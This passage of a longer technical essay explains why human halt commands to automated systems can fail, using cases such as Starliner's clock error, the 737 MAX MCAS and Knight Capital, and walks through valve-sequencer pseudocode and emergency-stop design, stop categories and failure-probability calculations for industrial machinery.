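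An abort must also not put the public at greater risk than letting the flight continue. If a rocket fails over a city, destroying it there could be worse than waiting until it has passed, so the safest limit isn't always the earliest one.

The details are still changing. The FAA (2025) has drafted guidance on the middle category in the table, and an Aerospace Rulemaking Committee has recommended a simpler way to show that a system meets the stricter rules.

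### When a crew is aboard

Part 450's flight abort rules protect the public and do not cover the people on the rocket, except where a pilot is part of the safety system. In that case, an abort may mean the pilot lands somewhere else. For a capsule on top of a rocket, NASA's human-rating rules add the protection described earlier, in which a destruct command also starts the crew's escape and delays the explosion until they are clear.

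This wait counts toward the total delay. If the rocket burns liquid fuel, its engines can shut down first, which stops the impact point from moving while the capsule gets away. On the early Mercury flights, the charges fired three seconds after engine cutoff. A solid booster keeps pushing until the charges open it, so each second given to the crew moves the impact point further. Engineers therefore have to place the limit further from the people it protects.

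This trade was not possible on the Shuttle, which carried explosive charges on its boosters and external tank but had no escape system to pull the crew clear.

### A mistaken destruct command

With an officer in charge, a rocket normally keeps flying unless a person acts. An onboard unit can destroy a healthy rocket because of a wrong limit or false data, and nobody can veto it.

In March 2024, an autonomous system on the Japanese rocket KAIROS ended the rocket's first flight within seconds of liftoff because its speed and thrust were lower than planned. The system worked as programmed, but engineers may have set the limits too tightly for a rocket that had never flown.

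US rules require strong evidence that a termination system will work. The older Part 417 required engineers to show by analysis that the system's predicted reliability was 99.9% at 95% confidence, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The FAA accepts that a system meeting the stricter rules in Part 450 is 99.9% reliable. Proving 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence by tests alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, because a system with exactly that reliability has about a 5% chance of passing that many. Engineers therefore combine tests of the parts with an analysis of how they could fail.

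These figures mostly concern the chance that the system fails when needed. A system could fire correctly 999 times out of 1,000 and still be prone to false alarms. Part 417 separately required engineers to look for single faults and unintended electrical paths that could cause unwanted commands. That analysis can't detect a limit that someone has set in the wrong place.

Adding a human veto would bring back the delay. In the earlier example, waiting three seconds for an objection would let the impact point move another 7 kilometres toward the town. The officer would also need independent tracking data, like the separate position check planned for Starliner's approach. If the radio link failed, the unit would have to act alone, and the officer would be unable to veto its decision.

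A mistaken destruct command on an uncrewed flight usually destroys the rocket and its payload, with debris falling in an area cleared for the launch, whereas a late command could kill people in a town. This difference makes a strong case for the onboard unit on uncrewed flights, provided engineers have tested its limits against the full range of normal flights. With a crew aboard, a false alarm is much more serious because it endangers them, so the case depends on how well the escape system works.

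An officer still has an advantage in situations the limits weren't designed for. On 25 January 2018, an Ariane 5 left French Guiana in the wrong direction because of an input error, but otherwise flew normally. Controllers let it continue, and its two satellites later corrected their orbits with their own propellant. The FAA cites this flight as an example of one that should be allowed to continue if the risk along its actual path is acceptable. For an onboard unit to distinguish such flights from dangerous ones, engineers have to calculate the risk of wrong paths before launch, as well as the risk of the planned path.

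## When the automation carries on after a human halt

A halt command can reach a machine in time and still fail to stop it. The command may trigger a step that nobody expected, lapse after a few seconds, or stop one part of the system while another continues. The cases in this section involve spacecraft, an airliner and a stock-trading system. The same kinds of fault can occur in a few lines of software controlling the valve due to open at 12:00.

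### Blocking a step that others were waiting for

When Boeing's Starliner team practised the capsule's return from the space station in a simulator, a simulated failure in one run meant that a step in the main sequence would not work properly, so the controllers inhibited it. According to Dempsey and colleagues, the controllers did not realise that the step's trigger was also holding back the commands after it. With the trigger gone, the sequencer ran those commands immediately and stopped only at the next trigger whose condition was unmet. By then the capsule was partly configured for re-entry too early, and the controllers had to back out of the configuration by hand.

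The same thing could happen to the valve if its schedule looked like this:

```
1. Wait until 12:00, then open the valve.
2. Start the pump.
3. Wait until the tank is empty, then stop the pump.
```

At 11:50, the operator inhibits line 1 to keep the valve shut. The sequencer skips the whole line, including the wait, and starts the pump ten minutes early against a closed valve. It then waits at line 3 for the tank to empty, which can't happen while the valve is shut, so the pump keeps running.

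A safer inhibit would block the action but keep the trigger. The sequencer would still wait until 12:00, leave the valve shut and then move to line 2. Line 2 would still start the pump with the valve shut, so the pump command also needs its own condition, such as a sensor showing that the valve is open. Operators should be able to see which later commands depend on a step before they inhibit it.

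The Starliner team learned in training that someone in the control room had to specialise in the automation as a whole. The job went to the flight activities officer, who on earlier spacecraft had drawn up the timelines for the crew and the ground. These officers developed tools to follow the sequencers and predict where one might get stuck after a failure.

Because the problem occurred in a simulator, it put no spacecraft at risk. In flight, the team would have had little time to undo a premature re-entry configuration. Starliner lands four to five hours after leaving the station and has only a few landing sites, whereas the Space Shuttle could take up to three days and had sites around the world. Simulator tests may also fail to reveal such problems, because simulators use simplified models of some equipment and their software may be older than the version that will fly.

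### Correcting one sequencer while another follows the old plan

Starliner first flew on 20 December 2019, without a crew. The burn to put it into a stable orbit was due 31 minutes after liftoff, and the software timed it with a clock that should have counted from liftoff.

Starliner's clock was about 11 hours ahead. The capsule had copied the time from the rocket before the terminal count, which is when the rocket sets the correct time for liftoff, NASA explained after an independent review. The capsule's software did not read the time again once the terminal count began, according to NASASpaceflight (2020). When the burn was due, the clock showed roughly 11 hours 31 minutes instead of 31 minutes. The software treated both the burn and the turn to point the engines as long past. Meanwhile, small thrusters fired at the wrong time to hold a precise alignment, which used up propellant, officials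 told SpaceNews that day.

Controllers in Houston had prepared a response in which they could send the onboard software the direction and size of a new burn, in effect overriding the original plan. This took several commands, because the separate sequencers for movement and pointing both had to switch to the new burn.

The radio link kept dropping out. NASA's review later traced the dropouts to radio interference, though a Boeing official had suggested on launch day that a handover between relay satellites might have left a gap. Some of the commands did not get through before the new burn was due to start. One sequencer began the burn while the other was still keeping the solar panels pointed at the Sun.

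Starliner then had to push itself in the right direction with thrusters facing several ways, which wastes propellant. As a simplified example, suppose three equally efficient thrusters point along three perpendicular axes, and the required push lies midway between them. Each has to supply 1/√3 of the push, so together they use 3/√3 = √3, or about 1.7 times, as much propellant as one engine pointing the right way. Starliner's actual figure would depend on its attitude and on how efficient each thruster was.

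The controllers tried to turn the capsule during the burn but only partly succeeded, because the commands again had to arrive at the right moment. Once Starliner was at a safe altitude, they ended the burn to save the remaining propellant. The propellant left was just short of what the capsule needed to reach the station and return to Earth. Starliner landed two days after launch.

The override did save the capsule. The controllers got it into orbit despite a poor radio link, and their final command stopped the burn. But the capsule had to forgo the docking, one of the flight's main objectives.

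*Sync points* might have reduced that loss. At a sync point, each sequencer waits until the others are ready, so the engines would not start before the capsule was pointing correctly. Starliner's software used sync points and cross-checks elsewhere, and Dempsey and colleagues wrote that the next flight would also have them for this burn. The wait needs a limit, though, because a capsule on a path back into the atmosphere may do better with an inefficient burn than with an aligned one that starts too late. A cross-check could have caught the fault earlier by comparing the mission clock with the time since the capsule separated from its rocket, or by raising an alarm when a burn that had never run appeared to be 11 hours overdue.

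Boeing had tested the software in pieces. One test covered the countdown and launch and ended just after the capsule separated from the rocket, and another began after that point, so neither carried the wrong clock through to the burn that used it. John Mulholland, who managed the programme for Boeing, told Aerospace America that a joint test with the rocket's maker would have exposed the error if it had continued through the burn. Boeing promised to simulate the whole flight from launch to docking in future.

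The missed burn also prompted engineers to search the rest of the software while Starliner was in orbit. They found a second error in the code that determined which thrusters fired when the capsule discarded its service module before re-entry. This error could have caused the module to hit the capsule. Engineers tested a correction on the ground and uploaded it before the landing.

Mike Fincke, an astronaut training for Starliner, said that a crew could have given the controllers more options. This is plausible because the crew's commands would not have depended on the radio link. However, the crew would have had only minutes to work out that the clock was wrong and correct both sequencers.

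### A function that starts again

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX could automatically push the plane's nose down. Pilots could stop it with a switch on the control column, but it then started again. MCAS responded to a sensor reading rather than following a schedule of commands, so the condition that triggered it remained for as long as the reading was wrong.

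MCAS was meant to prevent a *stall*, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. When a sensor indicated that the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose. Pilots normally use this adjustment, called *trim*, to keep the aircraft steady without constant pressure on the controls. According to the Aviation Safety Network, one faulty angle sensor could make MCAS trim the nose down repeatedly.

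This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Business Insider published a timeline of the flight:

- At 6:25:27 a.m., MCAS trimmed the nose down for two seconds. The captain interrupted it and trimmed the nose up for six seconds.
- At 6:25:40, MCAS started again. It activated six times over the next two minutes, and the captain interrupted it each time.
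- About six and a half minutes after the first activation, the aircraft hit the sea.

If the captain responded without a pause, he had finished his first correction by 6:25:35, so the correction held for about five seconds. AirInsight, reporting on the final Indonesian investigation, gives a total of 26 MCAS activations, an average of one every 15 seconds over six and a half minutes. Fortune (2018), working from early flight data, wrote that the trim system moved more than 30 times, a count that may include more than MCAS activations.

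Each time the captain trimmed the nose up, the halt took effect, but it failed because it didn't stay in force. The pilots had to keep repeating the correction while dealing with other warnings, and if a pilot undoes only part of each movement, the nose-down trim builds up with every cycle. The early data suggested that in the last 30 seconds or so, the pilots were no longer countering the nose-down trim.

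A switch in the cockpit could have turned the system off and kept it off. The night before, the computer had also commanded the same aircraft's nose down several times, and that flight's captain switched off the automatic trim, which then stayed off. The next crew apparently did not know what had happened, and Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' flight manual. They would have had to recognise a trim fault and look for the switch without knowing that the function existed.

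The Indonesian investigators also criticised Boeing's assumptions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing expected crews to respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds, although crews had not been told about MCAS. Boeing's simulator tests never covered repeated activations. If a test ends after the pilot has stopped MCAS once, it is recorded as a success even though MCAS can restart.

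A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and regulators around the world grounded the model. In Boeing's redesign, MCAS compares two angle sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It also activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome its effect by pulling back on the control column. The limit of one activation most directly addresses the failed halt, because MCAS can no longer undo a pilot's correction while the original trigger persists.

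### A correction that spread the fault

On 1 August 2012, a computer at the US stockbroker Knight Capital began sending unintended orders, and one of the firm's attempts to fix the problem made it worse. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the events in detail. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

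Knight's order router took in customers' orders and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to stock exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg afterwards. If anything started Power Peg again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

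In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that formerly switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and no second person checked the work.

When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. That server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out new orders for each one. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 for each customer order.

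Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, returning them to the version that had worked the day before. Because the incoming orders still carried the flag and the old Power Peg code was on those servers too, all seven started making the same mistake as the eighth.

Knight's staff were trying to repair the router, not stop it, so this was not strictly a failed halt, but it shows what can go wrong when people act on only part of a system. They changed the software on seven servers and left the faulty server and the flagged orders as they were. Disconnecting the router from the market would have been simpler and would have stopped all eight servers, whatever the cause. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and its technology staff had no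 clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Some strategies elsewhere in the firm did shut down automatically when they reached a profit or loss limit.

The people watching also lacked the information they needed. Senior staff saw large holdings building up when the market opened, but they couldn't tell from the account where the holdings came from, because it also collected trades from other sources. The account's $2 million limit was not connected to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen showed neither the limits nor any automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Earlier that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

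When the orders stopped, Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning, and it lost more than $460 million on them. Even a complete halt could only have prevented further trades. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

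The SEC objected in particular that Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders left for the exchanges. The firm had several controls further upstream, but the fault arose after them. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have shown 212 going in and millions coming out. A check at the exit also works without anyone knowing which server is at fault.

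### When the computer is the fault

A command to stop does little good if it has to pass through the computer that has failed. The American spacecraft Clementine had finished mapping the Moon and was on its way to an asteroid when, on 7 May 1994, a computer problem made a thruster fire until it had used all the propellant, according to NASA. The spacecraft went into an uncontrollable tumble. It is unclear whether controllers had any chance to stop the thruster by command.

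*Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997), an entry in NASA's collection of engineering lessons, describes a failure that closely resembles Clementine's, although the abstract doesn't name the spacecraft. Engineers had written a fix for a defective countdown timer, but a new version of the flight software was uploaded without it. The thrusters kept firing past their shutdown time, and the mission ended. The project had planned a *watchdog timer*, a separate clock that acts when the main computer fails to, but lacked the resources to implement it.

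Such a timer would have closed the thruster valves without relying on the software. It has to be separate from the program, because a second timer inside the same program might have the same defect or stop when the program did.

Controllers had better luck with LCROSS, a NASA spacecraft sent to strike the Moon in 2009. In an account published by NASA (2013), a team member recalls learning that the thrusters were still firing and that controllers didn't know if enough propellant remained to finish the mission. A sensor unit used for attitude control had reported a fault, and the firing stopped after controllers commanded the spacecraft to switch the unit off and on again.

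LCROSS still carried out commands while its attitude control was not working properly, so the team could remove the cause of the thruster firing. They were also lucky to have scheduled an activity early that morning, because otherwise the spacecraft would have used all its propellant before anyone looked. In 2021, by contrast, controllers noticed within minutes that the thrusters on the space station's Nauka module were firing, but they had no way to send the module a command.

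Designers can give a spacecraft a few commands that work even when the main computer is frozen, because the radio equipment decodes them and passes them straight to the hardware. These might restart the computer or cut power to the thruster valves. A restart is risky because the computer may lose its record of what people had told it to stop.

### A stop pressed 0.05 seconds before the valve opens

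Return to the valve due to open at 12:00:00.00. The sequencer checks for a halt at 11:59:59.90 and then spends a tenth of a second preparing the valve's electronics. The operator presses stop at 11:59:59.95. In this pseudocode, the notes after the # signs are comments for the reader:

```
halted = false

at 11:59:59.90:
    ok_to_open = not halted      # no halt yet, so this is true
    prepare the valve electronics

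at 12:00:00.00:
    if ok_to_open:
        open the valve           # relies on the earlier check

when the operator presses stop:  # 11:59:59.95
    halted = true
    show "HALTED" on the screen
```

| Time | What happens | `halted` | `ok_to_open` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:59:59.90 | The sequencer checks for a halt | false | true |
| 11:59:59.95 | The operator presses stop | true | true |
| 12:00:00.00 | The valve opens | true | true |

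An operator can halt a sequence before a valve opens, see the halt confirmed on screen, and still have the valve open. This can happen when the sequencer checks `halted` once, stores the result in `ok_to_open`, and doesn't check again before opening the valve. If the halt arrives after that check, it doesn't stop the valve from opening. This is called a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error, because the code assumes that nothing can change between the check and the action.

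Testing can easily miss such a short gap. Suppose testers press stop at a random moment in the last 10 seconds. The fault appears only if they press it in the final tenth of a second, so each attempt has a 1% chance of finding it. The chance of missing it in all of 50 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. They would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. They can test for the fault much faster by pausing the software between the check and the opening and pressing stop then.

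Moving the check to 11:59:59.99 would make the gap ten times shorter but wouldn't close it. The sequencer has to check for a halt and send the command in a single step that a stop can't interrupt. Programmers usually do this with a *lock*, which only one part of the program can hold at a time. If the stop gets the lock first, the valve stays shut, but if the opening command gets it first, the stop comes immediately afterwards and must start the sequence to shut the valve again.

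### A restart that loses the halt

The next fault doesn't depend on split-second timing. The operator presses stop at 11:58, and the sequencer correctly leaves the valve shut at 12:00 and the pump off at 12:01. At 12:03, a dip in the power supply restarts the computer, which runs this:

```
on startup:
    halted = false               # the halt is gone
    for each command in the stored schedule:
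        if command has not run and command.time <= now:
            run command          # catches up on missed work
```

The restart erased the halt but not the schedule, because the computer kept the schedule in permanent storage and the halt only in working memory. At 12:03 the valve opens and the pump starts almost simultaneously. They should have been a minute apart, but the catch-up code also removed the wait between them. The operator may have gone to inspect the tank, believing the halt is still in force.

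A programmer could have had good reasons for each of these choices. Clearing old flags at startup prevents a leftover halt from blocking the plant forever, and catching up on missed commands is useful for tasks like daily file backups. Both are dangerous in a system where somebody may have stopped the missed command on purpose.

### Correcting both faults

A corrected version checks at the moment of action, keeps the halt in permanent storage, discards commands that are too late, and resumes only when a person decides that it should:

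```
on startup:
    halted = saved halt record
    if the record is missing or unreadable:
        halted = true

when the operator presses stop:
    take the lock
        halted = true
        save the halt record
        too_late = valve command already sent
    release the lock
    if too_late:
        start the abort sequence
    show "HALTED" and the measured valve position

when a command falls due, or is found overdue:
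    take the lock
        if halted:
            leave it unsent
        else if now > command.time + command.max_delay:
            discard it and alert the operator
        else:
            record it as sent, then send it
    release the lock

when the operator asks to resume:
    discard overdue commands
    show the remaining commands and their times
    if the operator approves them:
        take the lock
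            halted = false
            save the halt record
        release the lock
```

If the operator presses stop at 11:59:59.95, the sequencer now detects the halt when it checks at 12:00:00.00, and the valve stays shut. If the operator presses stop just after the command has gone out, the software starts the abort sequence. The screen shows the valve position measured by a sensor as well as the halt flag, so the software doesn't report success based on the flag alone.

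In the restart case, the computer reads the saved halt at 12:03 and does not send either command. If the record is damaged, the computer treats the automation as halted. The ECSS standard for spacecraft is stricter and requires the onboard schedule to be disabled after every start, even if no one had stopped it. A spacecraft in the middle of an orbit insertion burn would need an exception.

The software also records a command as sent before sending it. If the computer fails between these two steps, the valve stays shut and somebody has to investigate. If it sent the command first, it might fail before recording it and send it again after restarting. Opening a valve twice may do no harm, but repeating an engine burn or a chemical dose could.

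Each command needs its own `max_delay`. A few seconds may suit the valve, while a command to save data could wait for hours. Discarding a late command is not always safe, as Starliner's first flight showed. The capsule needed the burn that seemed to be 11 hours overdue to stay in space, so silently discarding it would have been no better than what the software did. This is why the code alerts the operator. For a command the system can't do without, engineers should also prepare an alternative that people can approve quickly.

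The request to resume should be designed as carefully as the stop. If the screen shows only "Resume?", the operator may approve a schedule written for conditions that have since changed. The corrected code lists what will run and when. If the valve command has expired but the pump command has not, the operator can see that the pump would start with the valve shut. The pump should also have its own check that the valve is open, in case the operator misses this.

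The code still depends on every valve command passing through this one lock. A backup computer with its own copy of the schedule must read the same halt record before it acts, and so must a valve controller that accepts commands in advance. If the computer freezes after opening the valve, only a stop that works without the computer can close the valve.

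## How a dependable stop function is built

Factories already have stops that work without the control computer. A familiar example is the red emergency-stop button, and two international standards cover most of its design. ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015) sets out what an emergency stop has to do, whether the machine runs on electricity, compressed air or hydraulic pressure. IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the electrical equipment. Its current edition, 6.1, combines a 2016 text with an amendment (IEC, 2021). ISO is reviewing its standard and IEC is working on a seventh edition of IEC 60204-1, so details may change.

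Under both standards, the emergency stop button supplements a machine's guards and other safeguards and must not replace them. ISO 13850 exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### From the button to the motor

Suppose a robot arm is swinging a steel panel toward a worker, and a colleague presses the emergency stop. In a typical installation, the following happens within a fraction of a second:

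1. The button pushes two sets of electrical contacts apart.
2. Current stops flowing in two separate circuits between the button and a *safety relay*, a switching device that is independent of the computer running the robot's program.
3. The safety relay cuts the current to two *contactors*, heavy-duty switches that carry the motors' power.
4. The contactors spring open. The power has to pass through both, so either one can cut it off.
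5. The motors lose power, and springs clamp the brakes on the arm's joints.

The robot's program is not part of this chain. The safety relay may signal the stop to the program, but it does not wait for a response, so the arm stops even if the program has frozen or is causing the movement. Newer machines often replace the contactors with electronics that prevent the motor from producing torque, which counts as removing power under IEC 60204-1. Some replace the relay with a programmable safety controller. A dependable stop can therefore include software, provided the program that moves the arm cannot block it.

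Current flows through the stop button's circuits whenever the robot is free to move, and the robot stops when the current is lost. A cut cable, a loose terminal or a power failure therefore has the same effect as pressing the button. If the button worked by switching a current on, a cut cable would disable it, and nobody would know until an emergency. The safer wiring occasionally stops the robot when there is no emergency.

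Some faults can still defeat the stop button. If a forklift crushes the cable and the wires touch, current may bypass the open button. Having two circuits helps because the safety relay compares them. If only one loses its current, the relay stops the robot and blocks a restart until somebody repairs the fault.

Designers also add feedback from the contactors, whose contacts can weld together if they carry too much current. Each contactor has a small extra contact, linked mechanically to the main ones, which can close only when they have opened. The safety relay checks that this contact is closed before allowing a restart. Without this check, one contactor could weld shut while the other continued to stop the robot, and nobody would notice until the second one failed too. The extra contact shows only that the power is off, so engineers also measure the arm's speed where people need to know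 that it has stopped moving.

### Priority over other functions

ISO requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. While the stop is active, no start command may affect the operations it has stopped. However, the stop must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or putting out a fire. For example, if a press has stopped on someone's hand, a rescuer must still be able to open the press.

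Designers must work out beforehand what the stop will do, so that the operator doesn't have to think about it when pressing the button. One press must end the dangerous movement without creating new hazards or requiring further action from the operator. This may take a prepared shutdown sequence. For the tank in the earlier example, one press would have to stop the pump and then shut the valve.

Each button normally stops the whole machine. Designers can divide a production line into areas that stop separately if stopping everything would add hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but people must be able to tell which area each button covers. Otherwise, a worker might press the nearest button and stop the wrong robot.

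### Staying stopped after a reset

Pressing an emergency-stop button usually locks it in place until someone twists or pulls it out. This mechanical latch is a defining feature of the devices described in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 60947-5-5:2016* (2024). The button's position records the halt, so the record survives a computer restart that would erase a halt stored only in working memory.

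Releasing an emergency stop button must not start the machine, only permit a start, which takes a separate action. Under IEC 60204-1, workers must reset the stop at the device where it was triggered, and the machine can't restart until they have reset every emergency stop. If two workers press different buttons for different reasons, resetting one leaves the other in force. Going to the button also gives the person resetting it a chance to see why it was pressed. Under the same standard, the loss and return of a wireless control's radio link must not clear an emergency stop.

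A latched button still doesn't make it safe to climb into a machine. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start. Anyone walking past can release the button, so maintenance workers normally disconnect the power with a switch they can padlock.

### Three ways to stop a robot arm

IEC 60204-1 defines three *stop categories*, which differ in what happens to the power that moves the machine.

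| Category | What happens to the arm | When it is the safer choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its motors lose power at once, and brakes or friction bring it to rest | The controller may be at fault, or the arm stops quickly without power | The arm may coast or leave its planned path |
| 1 | Its motors slow it under control, then lose power | The arm is fast or heavily loaded, and the motors can stop it sooner or more smoothly | The braking depends on working controls |
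| 2 | Its motors slow it under control and keep their power | The arm has to hold its position, and losing power would add a hazard | A later fault could move the arm again |

Suppose the end of the arm is moving at 2 metres per second. With the power off, its brakes slow it at 4 metres per second squared, while its motors could slow it at 10. The stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration, so the arm stops in 50 centimetres if the power is cut at once and in 20 if the motors brake it first. An arm with stronger mechanical brakes might stop sooner with the power off.

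If the controller has failed and doesn't respond to the command to brake, a separate timer has to cut the power. If it does so after 0.3 seconds, the arm travels 60 centimetres at full speed and another 50 while the brakes stop it, or 1.1 metres in all. Cutting the power immediately would have stopped the arm in 50 centimetres, even with the failed controller. The timer can't be much shorter, because a working arm needs 0.2 seconds to brake.

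Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells users to keep people out of a machine's working area while it coasts to a stop. It also describes the controlled braking in a category 1 stop as "not safety-relevant", so engineers should not rely on that braking to protect anyone unless they have added monitoring.

An emergency stop normally has to be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment. On some robots, such as those with ABB's IRC5 controller, the safety inputs can start either kind of stop and the installer can change the configuration, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop* in the controller's manual.

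Keeping the power on suits routine pauses, such as when a robot stops for a worker to fit a part and then continues. It can also be safer when an arm is holding an engine block above someone's hands, because the arm may sag slightly when its motors lose power and its brakes take the load. IEC 60204-1 allows an emergency stop to keep the power on in such cases, but the equipment must check that the machine remains stopped and remove the power if it moves, without creating another hazard.

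The categories apply only to the power that moves the machine. If the arm holds its load with an electromagnet, the magnet may have to stay on after any of these stops. ISO 13850 mentions magnetic clamps and brakes as equipment that may need to keep working.

### When silence means stop

An operator who has fainted can't press a stop button. A *dead man's switch* lets a machine run only while someone holds it, so letting go counts as a request to stop. In the terms used earlier, the operator consents by holding the switch and withdraws consent by letting go.

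Robot technicians use such a switch when they have to work inside the safety fence with some of the usual protection suspended. IEC 60204-1 then allows movement only under reduced risk, for example at low speed, and only while the technician holds a control from a place where they can see the dangerous parts. Many of these switches have three positions. The arm can move while the switch is in the middle position and stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either.

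People find ways around switches that are tiring to hold. A driver might rest a weight on a pedal, for example. A driver who faints might also slump onto the pedal and keep it pressed. One countermeasure in IEC 60204-1 requires the operator to release the switch before each new start, so the machine can't be restarted with the switch taped down. Train cabs often have a device that requires the driver to respond at intervals. This detects a slumped driver, but a tired one may learn to respond without paying attention. Billings saw the same weakness in relying on pilots' consent.

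A watchdog timer does a similar job for a computer. The program has to send it a signal at regular intervals, and if the signal stops, the timer cuts the power or restarts the computer. The signal should come only after the program has done its work:

```
repeat every 10 milliseconds:
    read the sensors
    check the arm's position and speed
    send the motor commands
    if every step finished normally:
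        signal the watchdog
```

If another part of the software sent the signal, the signal might continue after this loop had frozen. With a watchdog set to 50 milliseconds, an arm moving at 2 metres per second could travel 10 centimetres before the timer acted. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but might stop the arm whenever the computer was briefly busy.

A watchdog can't detect when a program runs on schedule with the wrong data. Starliner's software was working normally when it treated the burn as long past, so a watchdog would not have stopped it.

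IEC 60204-1 also requires a machine to stop automatically if it loses contact with the operator's wireless handset for longer than a set period, although the machine may first have to reach a prepared position. The handset must warn the operator if the signal is weakening. When contact returns, the machine stays stopped until somebody deliberately restarts it.

### The chance that a stop will fail

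A stop function can break months before anyone needs it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, includes a way to estimate the chance that a stop function won't work when it is needed.

The calculation starts with *dangerous undetected failures*, such as a welded contact that nobody has noticed. Let λ be their rate per hour and *T* the number of hours between tests. If the rate is constant, the chance that the stop has failed *t* hours after a test is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when that number is small. It rises from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next, so its average is about

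λ*T*/2

With λ = 0.000001 (one failure per million hours) and a test once a year (every 8,760 hours), the average probability of failure is about 0.0044. A person who presses the button at a random moment has roughly a 1 in 230 chance that it won't work. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, point out that this is also the average fraction of the time between tests that the function is out of action, which here is about 38 hours a year. In most years the stop doesn't fail, but when it does, the failure lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it.

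IEC 61508 groups safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*. For functions that people or machines call on no more than once a year, each level has a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. The range is 0.001 to 0.01 for level 2 and 0.0001 to 0.001 for level 3, though a function also has to meet other requirements. For a stop used more often, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

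The fuller IEC formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also include repair time. An eight-hour repair would add only 0.000008 to the figure for this stop, or nothing if the machine stays off during the repair.

### Why a further copy helps so little

Suppose engineers add a second channel, from its own button contact to its own contactor, so that either channel can stop the robot. If the two channels failed independently, the chance that both had failed after *t* hours would be (λ*t*)². Averaged over a year, that chance would be (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.000026, which is 170 times lower than with one channel.

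In practice, some causes disable both channels. An electrical surge may weld both contactors, or a technician may set both up incorrectly. Engineers write β for the fraction of failures that the channels share. If all tests are perfect, the formula in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* becomes

(1 − β)²(λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

When 5% of failures are shared, separate failures contribute 0.000023 to the remaining risk and shared failures contribute 0.000219. The total is about 0.00024, and nine-tenths of it comes from the shared failures.

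| Arrangement | Channels that must work for the robot to stop | Average chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 1 of 1 | 0.0044 |
| One channel, monthly test | 1 of 1 | 0.00037 |
| Two channels, 5% shared, yearly test | 1 of 2 | 0.00024 |
| Three channels, 5% shared, yearly test | 1 of 3 | 0.00022 |
| Two channels, 1% shared, yearly test | 1 of 2 | 0.00007 |
| Three channels, 5% shared, yearly test | 2 of 3 | 0.00029 |
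| Two channels, yearly test | 2 of 2 | 0.0088 |

Adding a third channel barely improves on two, because a single surge could weld the contactors in all three. Reducing the fraction of failures that channels share from 5% to 1% makes the stop more than three times as reliable without adding a channel. A single channel tested every month is nearly as reliable as two channels tested every year.

The last two rows show arrangements that engineers use to avoid false stops. If two channels must agree before the machine stops, one faulty sensor can't halt it, but a failure in either channel can prevent a necessary stop, so the chance of failing to stop when necessary is double that of a single channel. Requiring two out of three channels to agree avoids most false stops with a much smaller loss of reliability.

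To make channels more independent, engineers can give them separate cables and power supplies, or build them differently. IEC 60204-1 suggests combining electromechanical with electronic parts, or electrical with hydraulic ones. Two identical computers running the same program would have the same programming errors. The formulas don't account for these errors, because λ covers only random equipment failures. The 5% is also an estimate, and it determines most of the result, so the second significant digit of 0.00024 means little.

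### A stop button that nobody tests

If nobody ever tests the single-channel stop, the chance that it has failed reaches about 16% after 20 years, and the failure would not be visible from the button.

A test that misses some faults leaves part of this problem in place. Yokogawa's formula for one channel divides the failures into those that the regular test can find and those that remain until the equipment reaches the end of its life. If a yearly test finds 90% of them and the equipment lasts 20 years, the average chance of failure is

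0.9 × λ*T*/2 + 0.1 × λ*L*/2

where *L* is 20 years, or 175,200 hours. The first part comes to 0.0039 and the second to 0.0088, for a total of almost 0.013. The 10% of faults that the test misses contribute more than twice as much as the 90% that it finds, and the stop is about three times as likely to fail as the simpler calculation suggests.

Pressing the button and watching the robot stop is a good test of a machine with one channel. A machine with two channels can pass this test even if one has failed, so testers have to check each channel separately or rely on automatic comparisons like those in the safety relay. Testers who check only that a light comes on when they press the button would miss a welded contactor.

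### What carries over to a spacecraft

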